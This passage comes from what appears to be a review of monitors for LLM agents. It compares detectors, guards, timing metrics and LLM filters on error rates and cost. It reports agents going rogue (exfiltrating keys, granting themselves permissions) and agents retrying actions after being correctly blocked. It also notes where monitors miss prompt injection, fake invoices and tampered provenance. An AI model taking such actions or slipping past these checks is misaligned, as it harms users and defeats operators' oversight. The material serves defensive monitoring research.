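Nearly all of the 1,000 messages stood alone, so the behavioural check had little to examine. Gosmar and Dahl therefore also ran it, along with the patterns, on the 100 synthetic conversations, which had 7 to 12 turns each. The behavioural check's FPR on these was 0.500. The table shows the results by type, counting each conversation in which at least one message raised an alert.

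| Type of conversation | Number | Flagged by patterns | Flagged by behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: repeated probing | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Attack: burst of messages | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Attack: gradual escalation | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Attack: switching between senders | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Benign: long conversation | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign: repeated questions | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The two methods together caught all 50 attacks, but the behavioural check also flagged every benign conversation with repeated questions. The check flags any sequence of four words that the same sender has used in at least two earlier messages. It would flag an attacker who asks three times for a password. It would also flag a Planner agent that asks three times for the "total price including taxes" because the Vendor agent keeps leaving it out.

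Requiring more repetitions before an alert would not solve the problem, since a patient attacker and a frustrated client can both ask five times. The check needs information about the content. Gosmar and Dahl suggest passing the check's result to the LLM judge or the Coordinator agent as one piece of evidence. They didn't run either judge on these conversations, so we don't know how well a judge would use it.

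The FPR was 50% because the test was designed so that half of the benign conversations contained repeated questions. If 2% of an operator's benign conversations contained them, and the check behaved the same way, the FPR would be about 2%.

Neither set of messages included collusion, in which several agents work together on an attack. This is a serious gap because one of the main reasons to monitor the whole group is to catch what no single agent can see. The experiments also covered only two small models and one set of instructions.

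### Checking where an action's data came from

A monitor can also wait for the agents to act. Most messages do no harm until an agent makes a payment or sends an email, and at that point the monitor can check where the recipient and account number came from. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, built a monitor on this idea. It records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request, from a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or from an untrusted one such as an incoming email. Each call then goes through up to three layers:

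- A classifier estimates the probability that the call is an attack. It uses 17 features, such as the share of values from untrusted sources and the number of earlier tool calls, and doesn't interpret the wording of the retrieved text. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above.
- An allowlist handles the calls in between. It allows those whose recipients, account numbers and similar values appeared in earlier benign runs and come from trusted sources.
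- An LLM judge decides the remaining calls by comparing them with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

With two thresholds, the classifier decides only when it is fairly confident. Calls that score between the two, where attacks and harmless calls overlap most, go to a check that has more information.

Sequeira and colleagues tested the monitor on 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, each working alone in a field such as banking or travel. An injection had succeeded in 2,081 of them. They trained the classifier on part of the data and tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. A single blocked action was enough to flag a run. Runs averaged about two actions, so longer runs would probably have more false alarms.

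The error rates below are averages over the seven agents.

| Monitor | FPR | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and allowlist only, where they reached a decision | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| LLM judge only, careful instructions | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| LLM judge only, basic instructions | 21.5% | 15.7% |
| All three layers | 3.6% | 3.2% |

The classifier and allowlist left 3.1% of cases undecided. In the full monitor, the LLM judge decided these cases, and both error rates were lower than with the first two layers alone.

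With careful instructions, however, the judge alone raised fewer false alarms than the full monitor. The full monitor caught slightly more attacks, but if 1% of runs contained an attack, it would be the better choice only if missing an attack were at least as bad as raising about 113 false alarms. The main benefit of the layers is speed. They add an average of 0.07 seconds to a run, compared with 2.4 seconds for the judge alone. They also give attackers fewer chances to manipulate the judge.

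The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. The basic version left out the reasoning steps and worked examples, and told the judge not to be "too paranoid". Its published false-positive rate was 18.0% and its false-negative rate was 24.5%. These totals pool all the runs instead of averaging over agents, so the banking agent accounts for half of the attacks. An operator who writes a quick prompt for an LLM judge cannot count on the error rates of a carefully tuned one.

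Sequeira and colleagues also built a version that replaces the classifier with hand-made checks, which a program combines into rules. This version needs less training data, but it sent 31% of decisions to the judge and had an FPR of 10.7%.

### Unfamiliar tasks

The false-alarm rate rose sharply when Sequeira and colleagues moved the trained monitor to the original tasks from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. With the classifier, the monitor blocked 35.6% of benign runs and missed 9.1% of attacks. The agents and tools were the same, but the requests differed. In the training data, users often gave at least one important detail themselves, such as the account to pay. In the benchmarks, a user might ask the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so every detail comes from an untrusted source, as it does in an attack.

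The travel planner works much the same way. Its client gives a budget and a destination, and the agents find the hotels and payment details on the web. The FPR of 35.6% may therefore be a better guide to its false alarms than the 3.6%, although it comes from only 126 benign runs.

The summary of *Agent-Sentry* gives much better figures for the two benchmarks, with 95.1% of benign runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. These figures come from the version with hand-made checks, which Sequeira and colleagues fitted and tested on the same runs to match the setup of two rival systems whose policies cover the whole benchmark. On runs not used for fitting, the same version's FPR rose from 4.9% to 12.9%.

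Some attacks would probably get past all three layers. The judge looks for instructions to the agent in the retrieved text, so it might well flag a line in a hotel guide addressed to AI assistants. It would be less likely to flag a fake invoice that differed from a real one only in its account number. The monitor relies on the agent to report where each value came from, and an attacker may be able to influence that report. In a multi-agent system, the record of the account number's source would also have to pass from the Research agent to the Vendor agent, which these single-agent tests didn't cover.

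Sending only doubtful cases to a judge can also lose many detections if the judge is weak. Dubey simulated a lightweight monitor that called a judge only when needed. With a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures, this setup kept 83% of the detections that the judge would have made by reading every step, using 8% of the calls. With error rates measured on a real judge, it kept 43%. The real judge caught all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which its context had become corrupted.

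### When every action looks harmless

Some attacks consist of several tool calls that are each harmless on their own. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checked recorded runs against exact rules about the order of calls. The runs included 483 attack chains of this kind from the STAC collection. More than 90% of such attacks succeeded in the original STAC experiments.

Rules of this kind can find a pattern spread across several calls, but the pattern may also occur in ordinary work. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), the monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of benign runs.

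Zheng and colleagues studied false alarms of this kind for agents that change shared data. As in Khan's example of the moved trip date, the data may change between the agent reading it and acting on it. A commit guard is a check made just before the agent's change takes effect. In one of their examples, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to promote it, or make it the official version. The table shows how three kinds of guard respond to different changes made between the reading and the promotion.

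| Change before the agent acts | Global-epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit updates the snapshot's record but leaves it valid | Block | Block | Allow |
| Someone writes a note elsewhere in the system | Block | Allow | Allow |

The global-epoch guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed, and the version guard blocks it if the snapshot's record has changed. The predicate guard rechecks the conditions for a safe promotion and blocks the action only if one fails. For example, the snapshot must have passed validation and must not have been promoted already.

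Zheng and colleagues tested the guards on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, including restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. They tested each guard with 1,600 harmless changes. The global-epoch guard blocked the action in every case, the version guard in 80% of cases and the predicate guard in none. All three stopped every action that had become unsafe under the conditions the researchers had written down.

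The version guard blocked the action after all 1,280 harmless changes to the record itself and after none of the 320 changes elsewhere. It made no mistakes in detecting changed records, but its FPR as a detector of unsafe actions was 80%.

The 80% depends on the mix of changes in the experiment, which Zheng and colleagues fixed in advance. In another test, 16 programs kept changing the records while the agents worked. Version checks blocked a safe action in 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of those changes were harmless, and in 45.5% when 70% were harmless. A team whose agents often add notes to each other's records would have many safe actions blocked.

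### Dangers that nobody listed

The predicate guard's perfect result holds only for conditions that someone wrote down. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that were not on the list, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The predicate guard let all five unsafe actions through. The other two guards stopped three of them because the record had changed, but missed the two where the relevant change was in another table.

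Choosing between these guards is like choosing a threshold, because a broad definition of danger catches some unforeseen problems but also blocks harmless work. An operator could combine the two by letting the predicate guard block actions and having a changed version only raise an alert. Work would then continue, but someone would have to read the alerts.

It also matters where a guard gets its information. The version guard let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the version number in the agent's request, and in none when it used the number the system recorded as the agent read the data. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version.

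An agent may retry an action after it has been correctly blocked. Zheng and colleagues tested this in cases where no retry was safe. Agents tried to repeat the action after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and saw a copy of the data that could be out of date. The retry rate was 26.6% when they saw the current data. It fell to 5.2% when they were also told that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which condition and its current value.

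## Experiments that measure when the alert comes

A monitor can block an unsafe action only if it detects the action in time. Recall doesn't measure timing, because an alert at the first harmful step and an alert at the last both count as detections.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set to measure the difference. It contains 9,429 runs, each with a single code agent, which writes and executes programs. In 1,386 of these runs the agent goes "rogue", meaning it does something harmful that nobody authorised, such as copying secret keys to an outside server or giving itself more permissions. A label marks the first harmful step.

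### Three measures of timing

Suppose a code agent takes 20 steps to move a company's data to a new server. At step 12 it starts sending customer records to an outside address, and it continues until step 20. The monitor checks each step before the agent carries it out, and the test records only the first alert. Felicia and colleagues calculate three measures:

- Early Intervention Rate (EIR): among the rogue runs that raise an alert, the share in which the first alert comes at the first harmful step or at most three steps later. Here, that means steps 12 to 15.
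- Intervention Gap: the step of the first alert minus the first harmful step, averaged over the same runs. A negative gap means that the alert came before any harm.
- Tokens Saved: the share of the text from the first harmful step onward that an alert would stop the agent from acting on. The average leaves out runs in which the alert came before the harm.

If all steps are equally long, four possible alerts would score as follows:

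| First alert | Counts as early intervention | Gap | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | No | −7 | Left out |
| Step 12 | Yes | 0 | 9/9 = 100% |
| Step 14 | Yes | +2 | 7/9 = 78% |
| Step 18 | No | +6 | 3/9 = 33% |

A detector that produced each of these once would have an EIR of 0.50 and would save 70% of tokens. Its average gap would be 0.25 steps, which looks almost perfect only because the alert that came seven steps too soon cancels out the late ones. Runs without an alert affect none of the three measures. Multiplying EIR by recall gives the share of all rogue runs with a timely alert.

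The three-step window suits harm that builds up gradually. If the agent had instead sent a single file of passwords at step 12, an alert at step 14 would still count as early, even though the passwords had already leaked. An alert about the travel planner's bank transfer would help only if it came at the same step as the transfer.

### High recall from badly timed alerts

Felicia and colleagues used 216 runs for their main comparison, half of them rogue and half clean runs of the same tasks. They built these runs from incident patterns they had not used while developing the detectors.

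| Detector | Recall | FPR | EIR | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Patterns first, judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The judge caught 103 of the 108 rogue runs and the text patterns caught 93, so their recall looks fairly similar. But the judge caught 92 runs within the window, and the text patterns caught only about 21.

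Much of the patterns' recall comes from false alarms. A rogue run counts as caught if any of its steps raises an alert. In the data-moving example, a pattern might match a harmless command at step 5 that reads a configuration file. The alert would be unrelated to the theft at step 12, but the run would still count as a true positive. The patterns also flagged 84 of the 108 clean runs, so they would probably have flagged a large share of the rogue runs even if no harm had followed.

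According to Felicia and colleagues, the patterns' EIR of 0.23 is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.24 that a detector would get by flagging every run at a random step. But the 0.24 doesn't fit their description of the data. They drew run lengths evenly from 3 to 20 steps and placed the first harmful step evenly between step 2 and the second-last step. A random step in such runs would fall within the window about 37% of the time, which would mean the patterns did worse than random timing.

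The test records only the first alert, so a detector that alerts often will usually be recorded as alerting too early. The patterns may also have matched the theft itself, but the test ignores later alerts. Ignoring them makes sense if the first alert stops the run. If alerts only notify a person, a later one at the right moment could still be useful, provided that the person is still reading them. A test of one set of 847 patterns can't establish Felicia and colleagues' conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time use.

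Timing can also change which of two good detectors is better. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, recall was 88%, compared with 95% for GPT-4.1-mini. But 97% of o4-mini's detections came within the window, so each model gave a timely alert in about 92 of the 108 rogue runs. GPT-4.1-mini's additional detections all fell outside the window, and it raised six false alarms, while o4-mini raised one.

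### Precision, and which test to believe

The full test set has 7,935 runs, of which 8.1% are rogue. At that base rate, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 0.60 for the GPT-4.1-mini judge and 0.089 for the text patterns. The 0.60 is uncertain because the judge's FPR is estimated from six false alarms in 108 clean runs. The 95% confidence interval for that FPR is about 2.6% to 11.6%, which puts the judge's precision between 0.42 and 0.76.

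Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% conservative because failure rates on other benchmarks are higher, at 23.9% on ToolEmu and 62.5% to 82.2% on AgentHarm. But those benchmarks use risky or malicious tasks to provoke harmful behaviour, so their rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. Felicia and colleagues also write that genuine rogue events are too rare in production logs for statistical testing, which is one reason they generated runs. If 1% of an operator's runs were rogue, the judge's precision would be about 15%, and at 0.1% it would be under 2%.

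The judge also did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 paired runs that Felicia and colleagues used to test variations of the detectors. Its recall was 62%, its EIR 0.59 and its FPR 36.4%. The text patterns had an FPR of only 18.6% on this set, which reversed the ranking of the two by false alarms. At a base rate of 8.1%, these error rates would lower the judge's precision from 60% to 13%.

Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more. The benign runs in the larger set came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, which they say made those runs artificially easy for the patterns and artificially hard for the judge. It is plausible that the shared templates helped the patterns, but it isn't obvious why they would make benign runs look suspicious to an LLM. An operator can't know which set is closer to their own traffic, so they would have to measure the FPR on their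 own benign runs.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote these runs as text, based on 127 incident patterns, and no agent carried out the tasks. The models' instructions specified the step at which the agent should turn rogue, so the harm has a precise starting point, which real logs rarely have. The break may also be sharper than in a real attack. Three security engineers who read 100 of the rogue runs step by step reached an EIR of 0.92, so people also found the break easy to locate.

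### Timing with several agents

The three measures can be applied to an LLM multi-agent system, but someone first has to decide where the harm begins. In the travel planner, the harm could begin when the Research agent copies the false prepayment rule into its summary, or when the Vendor agent prepares the transfer. If these are steps 6 and 12 of the shared log, an alert at step 6 has a gap of zero by the first definition and −6 by the second, so the most useful alert would count as a false alarm under the second.

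The window also needs adjusting. If five agents take turns, three steps in the shared log may pass before the compromised agent acts again, but those steps may take only a second if the agents work in parallel.

The error rates probably don't apply to multi-agent systems, because groups of agents tend to produce longer logs. On the larger set, the judge's EIR was 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. Showing the judge more of the log did not solve the problem, since its EIR was 0.59 when it saw the five preceding steps and 0.55 when it saw the whole history.

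### Waiting for evidence of a failure

Similarly, a monitor for ordinary failures has to recognise that a run has gone wrong while there is still time to fix it. Dubey's monitor uses CUSUM to add up evidence that an agent's behaviour has changed after the failure begins. Dubey set its threshold so that about 5% of healthy validation runs would raise a false alarm.

In a simulation, the monitor caught 71% of failures, with a realised false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The average lead, meaning the time between the alert and the end of the run, was 4.6 steps. However, a program generated the measurements without any language model, so this lead is not evidence about real agents.

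The monitor needs several steps of evidence, which explains why it caught more failures on one model than on another in a test with real agents. Dubey gave the same long research task to agents running on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the same false-alarm limit, the monitor caught 57% of the Qwen failures and 38% of the Gemini failures. The Qwen agents typically continued for eight steps after the failure started, and the Gemini agents for four. Among failures with similar numbers of steps left, the detection rates were nearly equal, at 56% and 53%. An operator who wants earlier alerts from a monitor like this one has to accept more missed failures or more false alarms.

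Exact checks can detect some failures without the wait. One of Dubey's checks tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return. It raised no alert on 1,825 healthy runs and flagged 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the content. Across all types of failure, 215 of its 218 alerts came within one step of the start. But the check can't detect a wrong price in the right format, and it caught no failures of several other types.

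Two other checks depend on the agent's final answer, so their alerts come at the end of the run. One recalculates the total in the answer from the tool results, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the behavioural monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again without a false alarm.

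Even an alert that late can help if nobody has acted on the answer yet. Dubey returned failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Retrying without further information fixed 16% of the failures, and telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. Retrying this way would work for the travel planner if the mistake were a wrong total in a proposed itinerary, but not if the Vendor agent had already paid.

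### Raising the alarm at the decisive error

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a language model to raise an alarm at the decisive error in a multi-agent run, which they define as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. After every step, the model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm naming the faulty step and the responsible agent.

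AgentForesight-7B is a model small enough to run alongside the agents. Its training examples include pairs that differ by one step: one stops just before the decisive error, where the right answer is to continue, and the other includes the error, where the right answer is an alarm. Further training rewards the model for naming the right step and agent.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,272 runs, mostly from pairs of agents such as a code writer and a tester, and held out about 15% of them for testing. They set no fixed false-alarm limit but considered a monitor deployable if it raised an alarm in at most 20% of safe runs and named the right step in at least half of the failing ones. Of ten models, only theirs qualified:

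| Model | Safe runs with an alarm | Failing runs with the right step named |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% |

AgentForesight-7B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about equally good at finding the step where a run went wrong, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no special training for the task, interrupted 18 times as many safe runs. We can estimate from the published F1 score that AgentForesight-7B raised no alarm in roughly a fifth of the failing runs and named the wrong step in nearly another fifth.

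The false-alarm rate of 2.4% is probably lower than it would be in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as safe only if it succeeded with no invalid tool calls and an LLM judge found every step in line with its goal. It made sense to exclude messier successes from training, since the model might have learned from them to ignore warning signs. But real agents often make a mistake and recover, and those are the benign runs most likely to trigger an alarm.

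The results also don't show how early the alarms came. When AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm in a failing run, the step it named was on average 0.59 steps away from the decisive error. But the model can name an earlier step than the current one. If the decisive error is at step 3 and the model correctly names it at step 15, the distance is zero but the alarm comes 12 steps late. Measuring lead time requires knowing the step at which the alarm went off.

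On Who&When, an outside collection of failed multi-agent runs, AgentForesight-7B identified the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't come from the same number of runs, so Zhang and colleagues probably calculated each model's accuracy only over the runs where it raised an alarm. If so, the comparison leaves out missed failures. It can't measure false alarms either, because the collection contains no successful runs.

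On their collection, Dubey's monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, because most failing runs ended before enough evidence had built up. A model that understands the content can recognise an error from a single step, but it costs far more to run.

### Predicting failure before it happens

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, tried to predict failures using training data that record only how each run ended, with no labels for individual steps. After each step, a small neural network estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. With a horizon of three, the network has to recognise failures that are close, while an unlimited horizon requires it to predict whether the run will ever fail.

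Huang and colleagues tested the method on runs from four benchmarks for agents that browse websites, serve customers or operate computers. They set the thresholds so that about 10% of successful runs would raise a false alarm. As with CRC Monitor, this limit holds only on average.

Averaged over horizons, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Its average lead was between 0.15 and 0.39, apparently as a share of the run's length, which would be three to eight steps in a run of 20. In one failed run, an agent trying to restore a customer's picture messaging called a tool that didn't exist and repeated several repairs without changing the phone's network mode. The alert came at step 13, seven steps before the agent gave up.

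Longer horizons always gave more lead time, but not always higher recall. On one benchmark, recall fell steadily as the finite horizons grew longer. Huang and colleagues explain that a long horizon labels many steps as risky when the failure is still far away, which makes those labels noisier. The operator therefore has to choose a horizon as well as a threshold.

Two older methods caught 81% to 100% of failures on three of the benchmarks at the same nominal false-alarm limit, so an operator who considered only recall might prefer them to the new monitor. But their alerts came just before the end, with an average lead of 0.03 to 0.12. The value of the new monitor's additional lead depends on what the operator could do with it, and Huang and colleagues did not test any interventions.

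Measuring lead from the end of the run also has a weakness, because it gives a monitor credit for a long lead even when the alert comes at step 2 and the first mistake at step 15. *StepShield* would count that alert as premature. Either view can be right, depending on why the run fails. A hard task or a missing tool may make failure likely from the start, which can justify an alert before the first mistake. But an agent that will read a poisoned web page at step 15 may look normal at step 2, and an alert at that point would be correct only by luck.

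Success is an imperfect label too. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules based on a retailer's policies, for example that an agent may cancel an order only while it is pending. Of 265 successful customer-service runs, 21 broke at least one rule. An alert on one of those 21 runs would count as a false alarm, although the retailer might well want to know about the violation.

### Stopping a run in its first steps

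The earliest predictions come from a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read these activations, and uses them to abort runs that are likely to fail. According to Dubey, such probes can predict failure from the first round, much earlier than an agent's visible behaviour allows. In the experiments, the probes did better than monitors limited to visible behaviour, and adding behavioural data to the probes did not improve them.

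The method aims to save computing time by stopping doomed runs early. Missing a doomed run wastes some computation, but stopping a good one loses a correct answer, so the method limits the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. These false alarms can accumulate because it checks the run in several rounds. Two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue may together let only 96% through.

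An operator also has to decide how to divide the permitted mistakes among the rounds. *Doomed from the Start* reports that it is best to allow them when failures become predictable. A strict check in the first round might use up the whole allowance before much evidence is available. The method saved more computation than it used in every setting tested, but this result doesn't show how many failing runs it missed.

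Probes require the model's internal activations, which companies that sell API access to their models usually don't provide. In a multi-agent system, the operator would need activations from every agent, or would have to rely on visible behaviour for some of them.

### Finding the faulty step

To repair a run, the operator also needs to know where it went wrong. The operator has to go back to a step before the error to remove it, but going back too far repeats work that was fine. *TrajAD*, which describes the small model that checks an agent's record during the run, tests how accurately such a model finds the first faulty step.

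The test uses 63,484 runs, half of them normal. The researchers made each faulty run by altering one step of a normal run and having a language model write the following steps. Some alterations made the task fail. Others added useless detours or made the agent continue when the task was already finished or impossible.

The fine-tuned model detected faults with a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%. It identified the right step in 53.75% of cases. To count as correct, its answer had to give the exact step number and quote or describe the faulty content closely enough. The researchers added the second condition because models sometimes guessed the right number without recognising the fault. Scores could reach about 71.5% when only the step number had to match. Four general-purpose models without special training, including one twice as large as the fine-tuned model, scored below 10% on the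 stricter measure.

Locating faults also transferred less well than detecting them. When the researchers left household tasks out of the training data and tested on them, the detection score was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% with full training, but the share of correctly located steps fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. On an unfamiliar kind of task, an operator could therefore get a correct alert and still return the run to the wrong step in most cases.

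The model in these tests also read complete runs, including everything after the error. During a live run it would have less information, especially in the first steps after an error, when returning to an earlier step would save the most work.

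## Experiments with benign filters placed after the detector

Returning a run to the wrong step wastes work, and so does interrupting a healthy run over a false alarm. A benign filter is meant to dismiss false alarms before anyone acts on them.

### What a filter can change

The travel planner's monitor catches 15 of 20 threat messages and raises 18 false alarms. Suppose a filter passes 12 of the 15 true alerts and 6 of the 18 false alarms, so the monitor now catches 12 threats. Even a perfect filter would leave recall at 0.75, because the five threats that the detector missed never reach the filter. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, where a website scanner followed by an LLM can't find more than the scanner alone.

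In general,

final recall = detector's recall × share of true alerts that the filter passes

final FPR = detector's FPR × share of false alarms that the filter passes

In the example, recall falls to 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, and the FPR falls to 0.10 × 0.33 = 0.033. Precision rises from 0.45 to 0.67.

A filter raises precision whenever it passes a larger share of true alerts than of false alarms, which is easy to achieve. It is worthwhile only if the false alarms it removes would have done more harm than the threats it dismisses. This filter removes 12 false alarms and dismisses three threats, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

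### A classification agent with a "benign" label

In *LumiMAS*, the filter is the LLM agent that classifies flagged runs. Any label except "benign" keeps the alert, so the system still reports a threat that the agent mistakes for another type of failure.

Solomon and colleagues tested their detectors with and without this agent. The table shows the results for the combined detector on the CrewAI applications. Each test had 100 failures and 100 benign runs.

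| Failure | Recall without filter | Recall with filter | FPR without filter | FPR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Bias | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Direct injection: false information | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Direct injection: forced retries | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Direct injection: backdoor | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
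| Memory poisoning | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

Solomon and colleagues report that the filter lowers the FPR by about 60% on average, with "only a slight decrease in recall". They don't give averages for the combined detector, but averaged over the seven rows, its FPR falls from 0.279 to 0.100 and its recall from 0.763 to 0.676. The filter passes 36% of the false alarms and 89% of the true alerts. Many operators would not call the decrease in recall slight, because it raises the share of missed failures by more than a third, from 0.237 to 0.324.

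The filter helped most where the detector was weak. On memory poisoning, the detector flagged 64 attacks and 64 benign runs, so its alerts did not help tell the two apart. The LLM filter dismissed 42 of the false alarms and only four of the true alerts, so in effect it did the detecting. On the backdoor attack, the filter removed 23 false alarms and dismissed one true alert.

The detector was already accurate on indirect prompt injection, where the filter removed three false alarms but also dismissed 12 real attacks. On bias, it removed six false alarms and dismissed seven real cases. It also dismissed 17 of the 100 attacks that forced the agents to keep retrying, all of which the detector had caught. The detector could measure the extra time and tokens those attacks used, but an LLM reading the log may have seen only an agent with formatting trouble.

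The filter also seems to judge the same alerts differently from one test to the next. The tests of the three direct injections used the same benign runs, and the detector raised 27 false alarms on them in each test. The filter let seven through in one test and four in each of the other two. The difference is small with so few alerts, but a consistent filter would have let the same number through every time.

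The LangGraph applications showed a similar pattern. Averaged over four tests, the combined detector's FPR fell from 0.288 to 0.058 and its recall from 0.880 to 0.798. The worst loss came from false information planted in the trip planner, where the filter dismissed 18 of the 74 attacks the detector had caught.

To predict a filter's effect, an operator has to test it on the detector's own alerts. In a separate test, the classification agent recognised 95% of benign logs as benign. If it had done as well on the false alarms, the combined detector's FPR would have fallen to 0.014 instead of 0.100. The separate test may have used a different mix of applications, but we should expect some gap because a detector forwards only the benign runs that look suspicious.

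### Delay and tokens

With the filter on, the published overhead on CrewAI averages about 10 seconds and 27,000 tokens. These figures rise with the share of runs the detector flagged, so they are probably averages over all runs, including those the filter did not process. Dividing by the share of flagged runs gives roughly 19 seconds and 51,000 tokens per alert.

A delay of nineteen seconds matters little if a person will spend five minutes on the alert, but it matters more if the alert is supposed to stop a bank transfer.

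Solomon and colleagues argue that running the filtering agent only on flagged runs uses far fewer tokens than having an LLM examine every run. That is clearly true compared with their agent-based judge, which used over a million tokens per decision, but their plain LLM judge averaged only about 4,000. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs a day, the detector raises about 2,795 alerts, and filtering them would take around 140 million tokens. If the plain judge's 4,000 tokens cover a whole run, it could read all 10,000 runs with 40 million tokens. The filter uses fewer tokens than the plain judge only if the detector flags few runs or the filter reads shorter logs.

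### When the filter pays

The next table applies the filter's average rates above to 10,000 runs a day, with the same assumed numbers of compromised runs as before. Solomon and colleagues did not publish the resulting figures. The last column shows how many false alarms the filter removes for each real attack it dismisses.

| Compromised runs per 10,000 | Precision without filter | Precision with filter | False alarms removed per attack dismissed |
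|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 0.27% | 0.67% | about 2,050 |
| 100 (1%) | 2.7% | 6.4% | about 200 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 23% | 43% | about 18 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 73% | 87% | about 2 |

With ten compromised runs a day, the filter cuts daily false alarms from 2,787 to 999 but also dismisses an average of 0.87 attacks a day. It is therefore worth using only if a missed attack costs less than about 2,050 false alarms, or about $10,000 at the earlier estimate of $5 per false alarm. An operator whose worst likely loss is a wasted hotel search should use the filter, but one whose agents can move large sums should probably not let it delete alerts.

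On a balanced set, the same filter is worth using only if a miss does less than about twice the harm of a false alarm. The usual test sets therefore make a filter look much less useful than it would be in a deployment where attacks are rare.

This calculation assumes that someone reads every remaining alert. The filter cuts the reading time from 233 hours a day to about 84. If a team has only 84 hours a day and reads unfiltered alerts at random, it will get through 36% of them and find fewer than three of the ten attacks. With the filter, it can read all the remaining alerts and find nearly seven. The filter can therefore help an overloaded team find more attacks, even though it lowers the monitor's recall.

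The filter's mistakes are also hard to notice. Only about one in 2,050 dismissed alerts is a real attack, so a reviewer who checked 100 of them each week would take about five months, on average, to find one. It would be easier to test the filter by staging attacks and counting how many of the resulting alerts it dismisses.

### LLM filters for computer security alerts

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested LLM filters for computer security alerts on a simulated company network. These alerts concern people, devices and programs instead of groups of LLM agents. About 420,000 events a day produced 85 alerts for the LLM. The LLM read up to 25 of the events behind each alert, along with background such as a person's role and usual hours. A "benign" verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

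The main test covered a day and a half, with 49 false alarms and 65 true alerts. In 59 alerts, the events shown to the LLM included part of an attack. The detector had caught 39 of 73 attacks, some of them with several alerts.

| Filter | False alarms per day | Closed alerts that showed an attack | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
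| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limited authority | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms, far more than the agent in *LumiMAS*, but they also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed them an attack. Gemini 4 removed about 44 false alarms and dismissed 12 attacks, so in this simulation it would be worth using only if a miss were less than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The simulated network had only 200 employees but suffered 49 attacks a day. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the filter's error rates stayed the same, that threshold would be about 370.

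An attack can still be detected after the filter closes one of its alerts, because another alert may survive. Gemini 4 closed 21 alerts but missed only 12 attacks. If an attack raises three alerts and the filter passes each independently with a probability of 0.64, at least one survives 95% of the time. In practice the decisions may not be independent, because an LLM that classifies one step of an attack as harmless may well classify the next step the same way.

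Canale also tested a fixed policy (third row of the table) that let the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detector's risk score was below 0.9. The policy recovered six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had erased, but let through 4.6 more false alarms a day.

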